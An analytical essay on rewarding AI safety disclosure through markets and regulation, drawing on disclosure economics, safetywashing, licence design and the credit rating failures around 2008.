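# How rewarding AI disclosure can reward the appearance of predictability instead of safety

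## How markets and rules put a price on uncertainty about AI

AI developers depend on outsiders who cannot see for themselves how an AI system will behave. Insurers decide whether to cover the system and at what premium, firms and government departments decide whether to buy it, investors decide whether to fund its developer, and regulators decide how closely to inspect it. They generally treat a developer better when they feel more certain about what its systems will do. Some writers on AI governance want to use that preference, alongside regulation, to make AI safer.

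Outsiders can't reward safety directly. They see test results, audit reports and explanations of how a model works, and they reward the developer with the best evidence of safety. A developer can improve its evidence by building a safer system, but it may well be cheaper to improve the evidence without changing the system.

Economists call a product a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the idea to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who in 1973 added it to the existing categories of goods that buyers can judge by inspection or by experience. Repairs were the typical example, since a driver who pays for a new part seldom finds out whether the old one would have lasted. AI safety is much like this. A model with a 1% yearly chance of disaster will get through a given year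 without one 99 times out of 100, so its buyer can seldom tell it from a safe model by using it. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market whose customers cannot assess the service they need before or after buying it, and proves that no equilibrium without fraud exists. The theorem doesn't apply directly to AI because model developers differ somewhat from mechanics, but it is a reason not to expect competition alone to keep sellers honest.

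A label that reports accuracy cannot always distinguish low-quality AI systems from good ones. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), an experiment with a simulated market for AI systems, includes some low-quality systems whose measured accuracy equals that of the good ones.

### Risk, uncertainty, predictability and safety

A coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own, might occasionally harm a customer by deleting their files. If records of a million comparable jobs show deletions in a hundred of them, the odds are 1 in 10,000 per job, and an insurer can use that figure to price the risk.

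Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) uses "risk" for odds that people can measure and "uncertainty" for odds they cannot, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group of comparable cases. A newly trained agent with new tools, working in a company that has never used one, is close to a case of uncertainty. There are no logs from which to estimate its odds of failure, so it may be safer or more dangerous than its predecessor.

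The price depends on perceived uncertainty, which is how unsure an outsider is about what the system will do. Knight argued that people demand a larger reward for a sacrifice the more uncertain they feel about the benefit, and that this depends on what they believe the chances to be, whether or not those beliefs are right. Most people also dislike unknown odds in themselves. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, a pattern called the Ellsberg paradox. A developer can therefore gain by turning unknown odds into known ones, even if the known odds are no better.

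Knight listed six ways to deal with uncertainty: pooling many cases, leaving it to people who specialise in bearing it, controlling the future, predicting it better, spreading losses widely, and staying with safer lines of business. Each changes what happens, what somebody knows or who bears the loss. Knight did not include persuading outsiders that all is well, although this reduces the uncertainty they feel just as effectively.

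In *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhou, Casares and colleagues define predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate the outcomes that matter, such as whether a system will perform well or safely. They distinguish between irreducible randomness and ignorance that more data or better forecasting can reduce. Their formal measure is the smallest average error that any method in a specified family of forecasting methods can achieve on a specified mix of tasks, systems and users. A system therefore has no single predictability score. Its score changes with the range of tasks, so a developer who chooses the tasks has some control over it.

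Predictability is still valuable. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads, so a passenger can check the map and know when not to take the car. Others fail in patterns that no simple rule captures, so their passengers can't avoid the failures this way.

The same paper also shows that a model can be predictable without being good. A language model that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments is perfectly predictable if it always picks the right department, but also if it always picks a wrong one. Both models score 1.00 for predictability, with accuracies of 1.00 and 0.00. Nobody would buy the second model, but more realistic examples are easy to find. A chatbot that reliably helps anyone who wants to write malicious software is predictable, and that reliability makes it harmful.

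### The proposal to govern AI through markets

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that large firms hold back from adopting AI because they do not know how to measure or manage its risks. Some sellers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep their customers. They call this reluctance to adopt AI a market failure and propose to correct it with "market governance mechanisms", which use money to steer a company's conduct, and they discuss four of them.

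Insurance puts a price on risk. When premiums for commercial property rose, owners fitted new roofs and made other improvements to negotiate better rates. Auditing brings in an outside examiner. After criticism of its security during the pandemic, Zoom hired Trail of Bits and NCC Group to assess it, and later introduced end-to-end encryption. Procurement lets a large buyer set conditions, as NASA did for Apollo contractors and as the US military does with an annual budget of $916 billion. Due diligence, the checks investors make before committing money, directs capital towards firms that look like good risks.

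The roof is the most persuasive of these cases because a sound roof reduces storm damage and an insurer can inspect it. An AI model has very few parts that both reduce harm and can be inspected.

Tomei and colleagues want developers to publish standard information in seven areas: data, energy, the allocation of computing power, intended model behaviour, interpretability, open-source practices and adversarial testing. Under computing power, for instance, a company might report each quarter how much it spent on each stage of training, on safety work and on running its models. Interpretability covers methods meant to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings or its stated reasoning. Companies would disclose the techniques they use, aspects of the model's architecture and any biases they have found, though Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that full disclosure of this kind will require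 technical breakthroughs. Adversarial testing means feeding a system inputs designed to make it fail, and a company would report the risks it found along with the scale, frequency and outcomes of the tests. The aim is to reduce each complicated area to one or a few metrics, so that people without AI expertise can compare companies. Tomei and colleagues accept that such metrics may miss some of the detail.

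They expect competition to push companies to lower their risk, because a company that does so will attract capital, get better terms and win contracts, and its rivals will follow. The sums could be large. They estimate that 1% of the assets that big investment funds manage is about $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy allocated to AI safety in 2023.

Tomei and colleagues write that, for the purposes of disclosure, a "risk area is an area of uncertainty", and risk is not inherently negative. By this definition, a company lowers its risk whenever outsiders become surer about it, even if no accident has become less likely. But the prediction that competition over risk will lead to safer AI requires the everyday meaning of risk, the chance of harm, so the argument uses the word in two different senses.

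*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators, require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them, and judge the regulators by results. (Clark works at the AI developer Anthropic.) For self-driving cars, the result can be an accident rate. But governments can't wait to count the cases in which a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. For that danger, the paper sketches a licensing test of whether a regulator's work "warrants high confidence" that the model is not vulnerable, with a group of experts deciding what high confidence means. So when harm is rare and severe, regulators are judged by experts' confidence in their work instead of by measured results. The paper acknowledges that delegated oversight can fail badly, citing the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the supervision of Boeing's 737 MAX.

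### What the formula rewards

Tomei and colleagues express an investor's view of an AI project in a standard formula from finance:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

X is the financial outcome, and E(X) is its expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average. λ (lambda) is the investor's aversion to risk. The higher it is, the more each unit of spread reduces the outcome's value to the investor. RAV, the risk-adjusted value, is the certain sum the investor would consider as good as the uncertain outcome.

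Suppose the expected return is 100, λ is 2 and σ is 20. The value is then 100 − 2 × 20 = 60. If σ falls to 10, the value rises to 80, so the investor will pay a third more for the same expected return.

Investors don't observe σ, though, so they use an estimate in the calculation. If that estimate falls from 20 to 10, the answer is 80 whether the developer fixed the model, honest tests showed that it was steadier than people feared, or flattering tests gave that impression.

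A fuller example shows the effect on incentives. Suppose investors know that a developer's system is one of two equally likely kinds. The better kind has an expected return of 116 and the worse kind 84, each with a standard deviation of 12. While investors cannot tell which kind it is, the expected return is 100 and the overall standard deviation is 20, so the value, which is the expected return minus twice the standard deviation, is 60 as before. If the truth comes out, the better system is worth 116 − 24 = 92 and the worse one 84 − 24 = 60. This is the strongest case for disclosure, because money moves to the better product. But the developer of the worse system gains nothing from the truth and 32 from passing for the better kind. If a real upgrade to the better kind costs 20 and a set of flattering tests costs 5, the upgrade nets 12 and the tests net 27. Which option is more profitable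 depends on their relative cost and on the odds of getting caught.

Disclosure can also change the investor's risk aversion, λ. In a second formula, λ = λ₀ · e^(s·I), Tomei and colleagues let λ vary with the information gap I between the company and its investors. λ₀ is the investor's risk aversion when there is no gap, and s sets how strongly, and in which direction, the gap changes it. With λ₀ = 2, a gap of 1 and s = 0.5, λ is about 3.3 and the project with σ = 20 is worth only 34. Closing the gap raises its value to 60. With s = −0.5, which fits a boom in which ignorant investors underrate the danger, λ is about 1.2 and the project is worth 76 before any disclosure. Closing the gap then lowers its value by 16, so under this formula a company in the middle of an AI boom has no reason to be frank.

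This calculation leaves out harm to other people. If the model also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing damage worth 1,000,000 to people who have no dealings with the company, their expected loss is 100, as much as the project's whole expected return. The project's value stays at 60 if the law gives them no claim. Even if the law makes the developer pay, the developer can lose only what it has. If that is 200, the expected return falls by 0.02, σ rises from 20 to about 20.1, and the value drops from 60 to about 59.8.

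Tomei and colleagues concede part of this. E(X) leaves out costs to third parties unless somebody explicitly includes them, and σ(X) may not fully capture fines, legal liability or ethical breaches. They expect a careful assessor to add these items, but an investor has little reason to add a cost that somebody else will bear. Their case study of BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill illustrates the problem. BP spent $65 billion on clean-up and legal settlements and lost 55% of its market value. Damage to the Gulf of Mexico became a cost to shareholders largely because BP could be held legally liable for it, and the investor pressure that Tomei and colleagues praise came after the spill. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society, and the BP case supports their caution.

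### Safetywashing

The worry about appearances takes its usual name from *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong by the essayist Adam Scholl (2022). The word is modelled on greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl's example was an oil company that featured a two-acre butterfly preserve, which was cheap to maintain, in a very expensive advertising campaign. Scholl expected more people to present their projects as safety work as AI safety attracted more money and attention, and pointed to a start-up that described teaching models to use other software as the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter remembered hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl probably spread it rather than invented it. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) extended the term to companies that overstate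 how much they care about safety, for example by choosing whichever approach to safety suits them. Researchers studying AI benchmarks have since used it more narrowly, to mean presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety.

One reader of Vaintrob's post objected that the comparison with greenwashing is unfair. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, the reader argued, but experts disagree about what makes AI safe, so the accusation could be used to attack people who hold a different view. That warning is fair, but the disagreement also makes the underlying problem worse, because a market with no agreed measure of safety has little to check appearances against.

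Tomei and colleagues intend standardised disclosure to prevent safetywashing, because they blame inconsistent metrics and a lack of standards for greenwashing among funds that choose investments partly on environmental, social and governance (ESG) information. They also expect actuaries to be hard to fool. An insurer that believes a flattering report pays for the mistake in claims, which gives it a motive for scrutiny that an investor who plans to sell next year lacks.

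The point about insurers seems to me-free readers of balance sheets the better of the two.

It depends on claims data, however, and their own paper lists the obstacles: the models are opaque, and many products share the same few underlying models, so one fault can cause losses across many products at once. Insurers also care only about losses that their policies cover. Commercial AI insurance exists, but although insurers have a motive to find the truth about the risks, they have limited means of doing so.

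Standard metrics are useful because they make companies comparable, but a standard metric may still not track harm. A similar, smaller dispute arose in the comments on Scholl's post, where one commenter recommended a standard questionnaire for researchers who claim their work reduces catastrophic risk from AI. Critics compared it to the ethics forms that students fill in just before a deadline, and feared it would push people with nothing to say about safety into saying something. A defender replied that vague claims are easier to abuse than specific ones, and that a written answer at least gives others something to criticize. Both sides have a point, but the defender's argument holds only if someone competent reads the answers and has reason to challenge them.

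A developer can make itself look more predictable than it is in three main ways. It can practice selective disclosure, running or reporting only the tests that its system passes. It can test under narrow conditions, so that the results provide little evidence about the situations its customers will meet. Neither of these requires a false statement. The developer can also present an interpretability finding, such as an apparent explanation of why a model refuses dangerous requests, with more confidence than the method supports.

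## What economic models say about voluntary disclosure

Selective disclosure should fail when buyers ask why a seller left something out. If buyers are suspicious enough, sellers will publish even their bad results. Two economists built theories on this idea in 1981, and their work is still the best case for rewarding disclosure while letting developers choose what to disclose.

### The unravelling argument

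*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to explain why sellers disclose voluntarily. Buyers can see from its size that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. Buyers should likewise assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way and so prints the true number on the label.

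*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, by Smith at Stanford, applies the same reasoning to grades. Grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only students with 3.8 or more report theirs. Employers then guess that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of everyone below 3.8. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 can beat that guess by reporting, so they do. Now the silent students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 report as well. Economists call this process unravelling. It continues to the bottom because the best students below any cut-off are above the average for that group, so they always gain by reporting.

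Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters. The proof requires buyers who respond to reports. If buyers ignored every report, salesmen would have no reason to make informative ones. Milgrom excludes that outcome because a buyer who received precise information would want to use it.

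The result doesn't depend on competition. Grossman proves it for a monopolist whose customers deal with it only once, which is when a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. The result would therefore apply even if only one company sold the most advanced AI models.

Grossman concluded that when disclosure costs nothing, a law requiring it has no benefit and may do harm. Sellers who fear lawsuits release so much irrelevant material that buyers struggle to find what matters. But Grossman urged "extreme caution" about this conclusion because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

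The argument assumes that buyers can verify the evidence, that they know it exists, that disclosing it is free, and that buyers infer the worst when a seller discloses nothing. All four assumptions can fail for a developer's safety tests.

### When buyers cannot verify quality

Some facts about quality are too hard to check or even to explain. Grossman's example is a doctor who would have to put a patient through medical school to explain what makes one doctor better than another. Grossman suggests handling such cases with a warranty that pays out after an event both sides can observe, such as a breakdown.

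Suppose a coding agent is worth 100 to a customer if it works and 40 if it fails. A full warranty pays the customer 60 after a failure, so the customer ends up with 100 either way and doesn't need to know the failure rate. The seller's expected payout per customer still depends on that rate, rising from 0.6 at 1% to 12 at 20%. In Grossman's model, even the seller of a poor product offers a full warranty, because customers would see anything less as an attempt to profit at their expense and refuse to buy.

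A warranty gives developers a better incentive than any published test score, because they pay for actual failures rather than for seeming likely to fail. Tomei and colleagues found that some AI sellers offer unlimited indemnities, which are warranties of roughly this kind. However, the model assumes that customers can't affect the odds of failure, but an AI system's failures depend heavily on what people use it for. The model also assumes that claims average out across customers, which they won't when one fault affects many customers. Like the investor's formula, a warranty also leaves out harm to third parties.

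Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often. For example, people can buy theft insurance, but usually not from the company that sold them their burglar alarm.

### When outsiders cannot tell whether evidence exists

The buyer could assume that the apple seller had counted the apples. But an AI developer that publishes nothing about, for example, whether its model helps people make weapons may have found something alarming or may never have run the test. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

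Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so every value is equally likely, and a developer has evidence of its system's quality with probability q. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A developer with evidence publishes it if its system's quality is higher than the price buyers pay a silent developer. Developers with evidence therefore stay silent when quality is below a threshold, T, and at T a developer gets the same price whether it publishes or stays silent.

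Silent developers come in two groups. A fraction 1 − q of all developers have no evidence, and their average quality is ½. Another fraction, q · T, have evidence that falls below the threshold, and their average quality is T/2. The price of silence is the average over both groups, and it has to equal T:

T = [(1 − q) · ½ + q · T · T/2] / [(1 − q) + q · T]

Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution simplifies to

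T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If evidence exists half the time (q = 0.5), T is 0.414. T falls to 0.240 at q = 0.9 and to 0.091 at q = 0.99. Full unravelling occurs only when q is 1.

I would have guessed that 90% was close enough to certainty to shame nearly everyone into publishing.

When 90% of developers have evidence about their systems' quality (q = 0.9), nearly a third of all developers stay silent, and about two thirds of those are hiding bad results. When only half have evidence (q = 0.5), 71% stay silent, but only 29% of the silent developers are hiding anything. The rest have no evidence. Buyers pay them 0.414 for systems whose average quality is 0.5, so they in effect subsidise the developers who hide bad results.

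The formula also implies that there is no reward for improvement among the worst systems, where improvement probably matters most. When q is 0.5, a developer that knows its system is at 0.1 and improves it to 0.4 gains nothing, because it stays silent before and after and receives a price of 0.414 both times. With full unravelling, its price would have quadrupled.

One remedy is to let outsiders find out which tests a developer has run. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who have some chance of learning whether a firm has received information. The disclosure threshold falls steadily as that chance rises. But the firm's expected selling price also falls at first, and recovers only once the chance is already high. If AI developers are in a similar position, they have a financial reason to resist the first steps towards openness about testing, even if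 they would not mind the last ones.

### Costs, rivals and credulous readers

Verrecchia (1983) kept the assumption that everyone knows the evidence exists, but made it costly to publish. The cost might be an auditor's fee or the loss of a trade secret. A developer then publishes only if its quality minus the cost, c, is at least the price it would get by staying silent. In Smith's version of the model, the quality threshold for publishing, T, solves T − c = E[x | x ≤ T], where the right-hand side is the average quality of developers below T. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. Developers below 0.2 therefore stay silent when the cost is 0.1, and nobody publishes when it is 0.5 or more.

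In this model, publishing moves money from worse firms to better ones. Smith points out that it doesn't raise the average price, since buyers already estimate the average correctly. At a cost of 0.1, four fifths of developers pay to publish, and the average developer ends up with 0.42 instead of 0.5. Developers would do better on average if they could all commit in advance never to disclose. The spending benefits society only if it leads to something else, such as customers choosing safer systems or developers building them.

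A safety warning may hurt an AI company most by revealing information to competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes the evidence, defenders can patch their systems, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has pulled ahead and speed up its own research. Ding's example is Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Public records don't establish whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

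In the model, advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival speeds up to catch them, so when this is likely they withhold warnings more often than laboratories that are further behind. If rewards double what a laboratory gains from issuing a warning, then over part of the model's range the number of warnings doubles, but so does the chance that each one makes the rival speed up. The rival therefore speeds up four times as often. Checking only the published warnings would not reveal this problem, because every warning is true and the mix of advanced and less advanced laboratories issuing them is unchanged.

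Ding also finds that voluntary warnings are sure to reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory will then warn only when the protection outweighs the extra racing. Outside rewards remove that guarantee, because a laboratory may issue a warning for the money. In the model, the subsidy that minimises accidents is above zero only if the laboratory itself has little to lose from one, and even then it has an upper limit. The model is theoretical and covers only one warning and one rival, so I wouldn't base a policy on it, but it shows that even truthful disclosure can do the public more harm than good.

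The last assumption is that readers are sceptical. Suppose that a fraction n of the weight in the market price comes from people who take silence to mean average quality, 0.5, while everybody else reasons correctly. If disclosure is free and everyone knows the evidence exists, developers with quality below n/(1 + n) stay silent. When n is a quarter, that threshold is 0.2, the same as with a publication cost of 0.1. Laboratory tests of unravelling have examined how sceptical real readers are, which affects whether voluntary disclosure can work.

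### Showing only the best results

So far the developer has had only one result to publish or hide, but real developers run many tests, and readers have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one shown. The buyer is not fooled but still knows less than the salesman.

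Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, show that hand-picked results can be more useful than random ones. They compare the highest results from a large batch with the same number of results drawn at random, and find that for some kinds of data, including a true value plus normally distributed noise, the hand-picked results are always more useful. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* compares this to an examiner deciding whether to let a candidate choose which questions to answer from a longer list.

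Suppose each test of an AI system gives the system's true safety score plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer runs ten tests and shows only the best result, that result will be 1.54 points too high on average, but it will vary less than a single result would, with a standard deviation of 0.59. A reader who knows the developer ran ten tests can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than one random test would give.

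A reader who thinks there was only one test overrates the system by 1.54 points on average, and is much worse off than with a randomly chosen result. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in a draft of *Strategic Sample Selection*, state their main result for selection that the reader anticipates, and treat uncertain and unanticipated selection as extensions. For AI safety tests, I think unanticipated selection is more worrying, because outsiders seldom know how many tests, prompts or model versions a developer tried before choosing which figure to publish.

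The kind of noise also matters. An earlier version, *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), finds that selection can harm the reader when the data have thick enough tails, meaning that extreme results are fairly common. Suppose each test has a one in ten chance of giving a result that is far too favorable, by an amount that varies widely. In ten tests, the chance of at least one such fluke is 65%, so the best result is probably a fluke, and the reader can't tell how much to subtract even if they know how many tests were run.

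Even the favourable case compares one chosen result with only one random result. If the developer published all ten, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.32. So the finding is a reason not to dismiss selected evidence, but it doesn't justify withholding the other results. Economists have applied similar reasoning to companies that shop for ratings, which choose the rater instead of the result.

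### Rewards that move effort

Rewarding good results can also change what developers work on. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays its teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking. This can happen even if no teacher cheats and the scores reflect real learning.

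Suppose an AI developer's safety team spends four days a month on behaviour that outsiders test and four on behaviour that nobody tests. Investors then begin to reward test scores, and the team switches to eight days on tested behaviour and two on untested behaviour. The team now does ten days of safety work instead of eight, and the tested behaviour improves. But if a day on untested behaviour prevents three units of harm and a day on tested behaviour prevents one, the total harm prevented each month falls from 16 units to 14.

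Honest disclosure doesn't prevent this, because it can happen even when every published score is accurate. The effect of the reward depends on whether work on tested behaviour and work on untested behaviour compete for the same time and people. If they help each other, as when a better training method improves both kinds of behaviour, the reward raises both. If they compete, Holmström and Milgrom advise weakening the reward for the measured task, sometimes to nothing, or giving the two kinds of work to different people. A company could separate the work by setting up a safety team whose budget doesn't depend on test scores. Investors can't easily do this from outside, since they reward the company as a whole.

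### Why checklists leave a loophole

Regulators can set the tests themselves and let developers profit only if their systems pass. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study when this can work perfectly. In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence caps the developer's earnings based on how its system performs on test data. The regulator sees only a limited number of the system's outputs, so it can't be certain whether the system complies.

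In their terms, a market outcome is perfect when every developer that meets the standard expects to profit from entering and no developer that fails it does. The regulator then doesn't need to catch anyone, because developers know whether they meet the standard and those that fail it stay out.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu of licences exists if and only if the probability distributions of non-compliant systems' test results form a closed and convex set. The set is convex if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its own boundary.

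A rule that limits errors on each of two groups of users breaks the first condition. For example, if the limit is 10% per group, a model that makes errors on 16% of cases from the first group and none from the second fails, and so does a model with the reverse error rates. But a developer that answers each query with one of these two models, chosen by a coin toss, has an error rate of 8% on both groups and passes.

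No menu of licences can make entry profitable for the mixture, which meets the standard, without also making it profitable for at least one of the two models, which fail the standard on their own. Suppose the entry fee is 15 and the mixture earns 18 on average under some licence. Because the mixture uses each model half the time, 18 is the average of what the two models would earn on their own. At least one of them would therefore earn 18 or more on average, so its developer could profit by entering with that model alone. If the regulator cuts the payments until neither model is profitable alone, the mixture isn't profitable either.

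The closed-set requirement is more of a technicality. If models with error rates of 10.1%, 10.01% and so on all fail and can't recover the fee, a model at exactly 10% can't recover it either, so it must also count as failing.

When the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from any compliant system. Singh and colleagues turn that boundary into a licence that pays more than the fee on the compliant system's side and no more than the fee on the other. A limit on a simple average is therefore enforceable, while a checklist usually isn't. A system fails a checklist if it fails any item, so the non-compliant set is the union of the sets that fail each item, and a union of convex sets usually isn't convex. In the example, each group's limit would be enforceable on its own.

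Whether the coin toss is cheating depends partly on what the rule is for. Singh and colleagues correctly describe it as getting round the rule without improving the models. But each group of users does get an error rate of 8%, so the coin toss arguably delivers what the regulator wanted if the rule exists to protect groups from unequal treatment, and defeats the rule if it exists to keep badly flawed models off the market. The theorem shows that the rule can't work perfectly, but someone still has to decide which outcome counts as a failure. Mixing models is also an ordinary commercial practice, since some services already route each query to one of several models, and the framework covers them.

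Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem, each with a drawback. The regulator can also ban every mixture of failing systems. In the example, this would fail any system whose two error rates add up to 10% or more, including an honest model with 6% on each group. Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with a weighted average. With groups of equal size and a 10% limit on the average, the model with error rates of 16% and 0% would pass at 8%, even though the original rule was meant to prevent this.

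Simulations also test the idea. In one, a developer mixes three prohibited patterns of results in equal parts. A regulator that compares the mixture with each pattern separately grants a licence, but one that also compares it with mixtures of the patterns refuses. Another simulation uses pictures of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. With a fee of 15 and earnings capped at 250, the developer of a model that relies less on the background reaches the cap, while the developer of a model that relies on it never recovers the fee. Nearly all of the difference comes from hard cases such as waterbirds on land. The two models look much the same on easy pictures, so a test made only of those would have rewarded both.

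The theorem applies to many proposals that put the burden of proof on developers, and Singh and colleagues list Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets among them. But it assumes that the regulator's data are a fair sample of what matters. If they aren't, a market outcome can be perfect by the regulator's test and still fall short on what matters.

### What remains to be measured

The disclosure models predict that published results will be better than unpublished ones, and that companies will publish more results as outsiders learn which tests exist. They do not predict that safer developers disclose more often. In the version of Dye's model that Smith teaches, with normally distributed quality, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on the average or spread of quality. If everybody knows that one group of firms is better on average, buyers expect more of them, and the threshold for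 disclosing rises to match. The number of test results a company publishes is therefore a poor measure of its safety unless you compare it with the number of tests the company ran.

Managers are also more forthcoming than these models imply. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often managers issue forecasts of bad news. The models assume managers care only about the current share price, but managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over news they withheld. AI developers that expect to sell many more models have similar reasons to disclose, though a company racing to raise its next round of funding may care more about its current valuation.

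Deciding between these cases requires numbers that theory can't supply. How much credit a silent developer deserves depends on how often developers run tests without publishing the results. A reader can correct for a hand-picked score only by knowing how many other scores there were. Whether rewarding test scores makes a system safer overall depends on what happens to its untested behaviour, which is the hardest of these to find out.

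## Credit ratings and bank risk models around the 2008 crisis

For decades, investors and governments rewarded bonds with high credit ratings, which were meant to certify low risk. After the American mortgage market collapsed in 2007, researchers could compare the ratings with the actual losses, and in some cases with the calculations behind the ratings. They could make similar comparisons for banks that estimated their own risk.

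### How a rating became a price

Credit rating agencies grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it, from AAA for the safest down to D for default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. A good grade makes borrowing cheaper. When S&P and Moody's downgraded a $1.1 billion Chrysler debt issue in 1991, Chrysler's interest costs rose by $38 million a year, according to Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*

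Partnoy argued that by the 1990s credit ratings were valuable mostly because the law relied on them, rather than because investors learned from them. American regulators wrote ratings into their rules in the 1930s, and did so much more from the mid-1970s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to approve particular agencies. A pension fund that may buy only highly rated bonds needs a bond to have a high rating before buying it, even if the fund's own analysts think the rating is wrong. Partnoy called the agencies' power to decide how a rule applies a "regulatory license", and used it to explain why they prospered while their ratings became less informative. Licensed AI verifiers could acquire the same power. Even a senior Moody's executive, Thomas McGuire, warned in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings had become a "chronic sickness" in the business.

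A security's AAA rating had a measurable value for the bank that held it. Banks must fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) points out that the Basel accords, a set of international banking rules, required only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade securities (those rated BBB− or better). For example, if the other securities required $4 of capital per $100, a bank with $4 million of capital could hold $100 million of them or $200 million of AAA securities. The bank received this benefit whether or not the security deserved its rating.

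Regulation probably explains only part of the demand for AAA ratings. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) note that American banks still did not have to apply the second Basel accord by mid-2008, and that money market funds could meet their rules with AA securities, yet issuers typically labelled 70% to 85% of a deal AAA. They suggest that many investors simply took AAA to mean riskless. If so, investors can pay more for a label out of habit alone, and repealing the rules would not remove the whole premium.

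### How to make a AAA security out of risky bonds

Banks met the demand by pooling loans and selling claims on the pool, called tranches, ranked by priority of repayment. Junior tranches absorb the first losses, so senior tranches lose money only after the junior ones are worthless.

Coval and colleagues explain the method with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky ones. If the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond.

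For cases in between, write p for each bond's default probability and ρ (rho) for the correlation between defaults, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always coincide. Then

P(both default) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two bonds each have a 10% chance of defaulting, the chance that both default is 2.8% at a correlation of 0.2 and 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5. Checking the bonds one at a time would not reveal a wrong assumption about the correlation, because each bond defaults 10% of the time whatever the correlation is.

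An issuer who wants a AAA rating would also prefer an agency that is certain defaults are independent. Suppose another agency thinks they are probably independent but sees a 10% chance that they always coincide. Its estimate of the senior claim's default probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, nearly twice the certain agency's 1%. Coval and colleagues recommend averaging over uncertain assumptions in this way, and acknowledge that agencies that did so would award far fewer AAA ratings.

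A more realistic simulation in the same paper starts with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond has a 5% chance of default over five years, which puts it just below investment grade, and defaults within a pool have a correlation of 0.2. The senior 88% of each pool is rated AAA. The next 6%, the mezzanine tranche, is rated only the lowest investment grade. But if a bank pools the 40 mezzanine tranches and divides them again, 94% of this second pool is rated AAA. Both kinds of security are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs.

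The second round of tranching magnifies small errors in estimated default risk. If the bonds' true default probability is 7.5% instead of 5%, the bonds' grade barely changes, but the mezzanine tranche of the second pool falls from AAA into the BBB range. At 10%, that tranche loses half its expected value. The senior tranches of the original pools are much less sensitive to these errors, and Coval and colleagues think that only an economic catastrophe would seriously damage them. So tranching can make securities safer, but repeating it with loans whose risks nobody had measured well caused problems.

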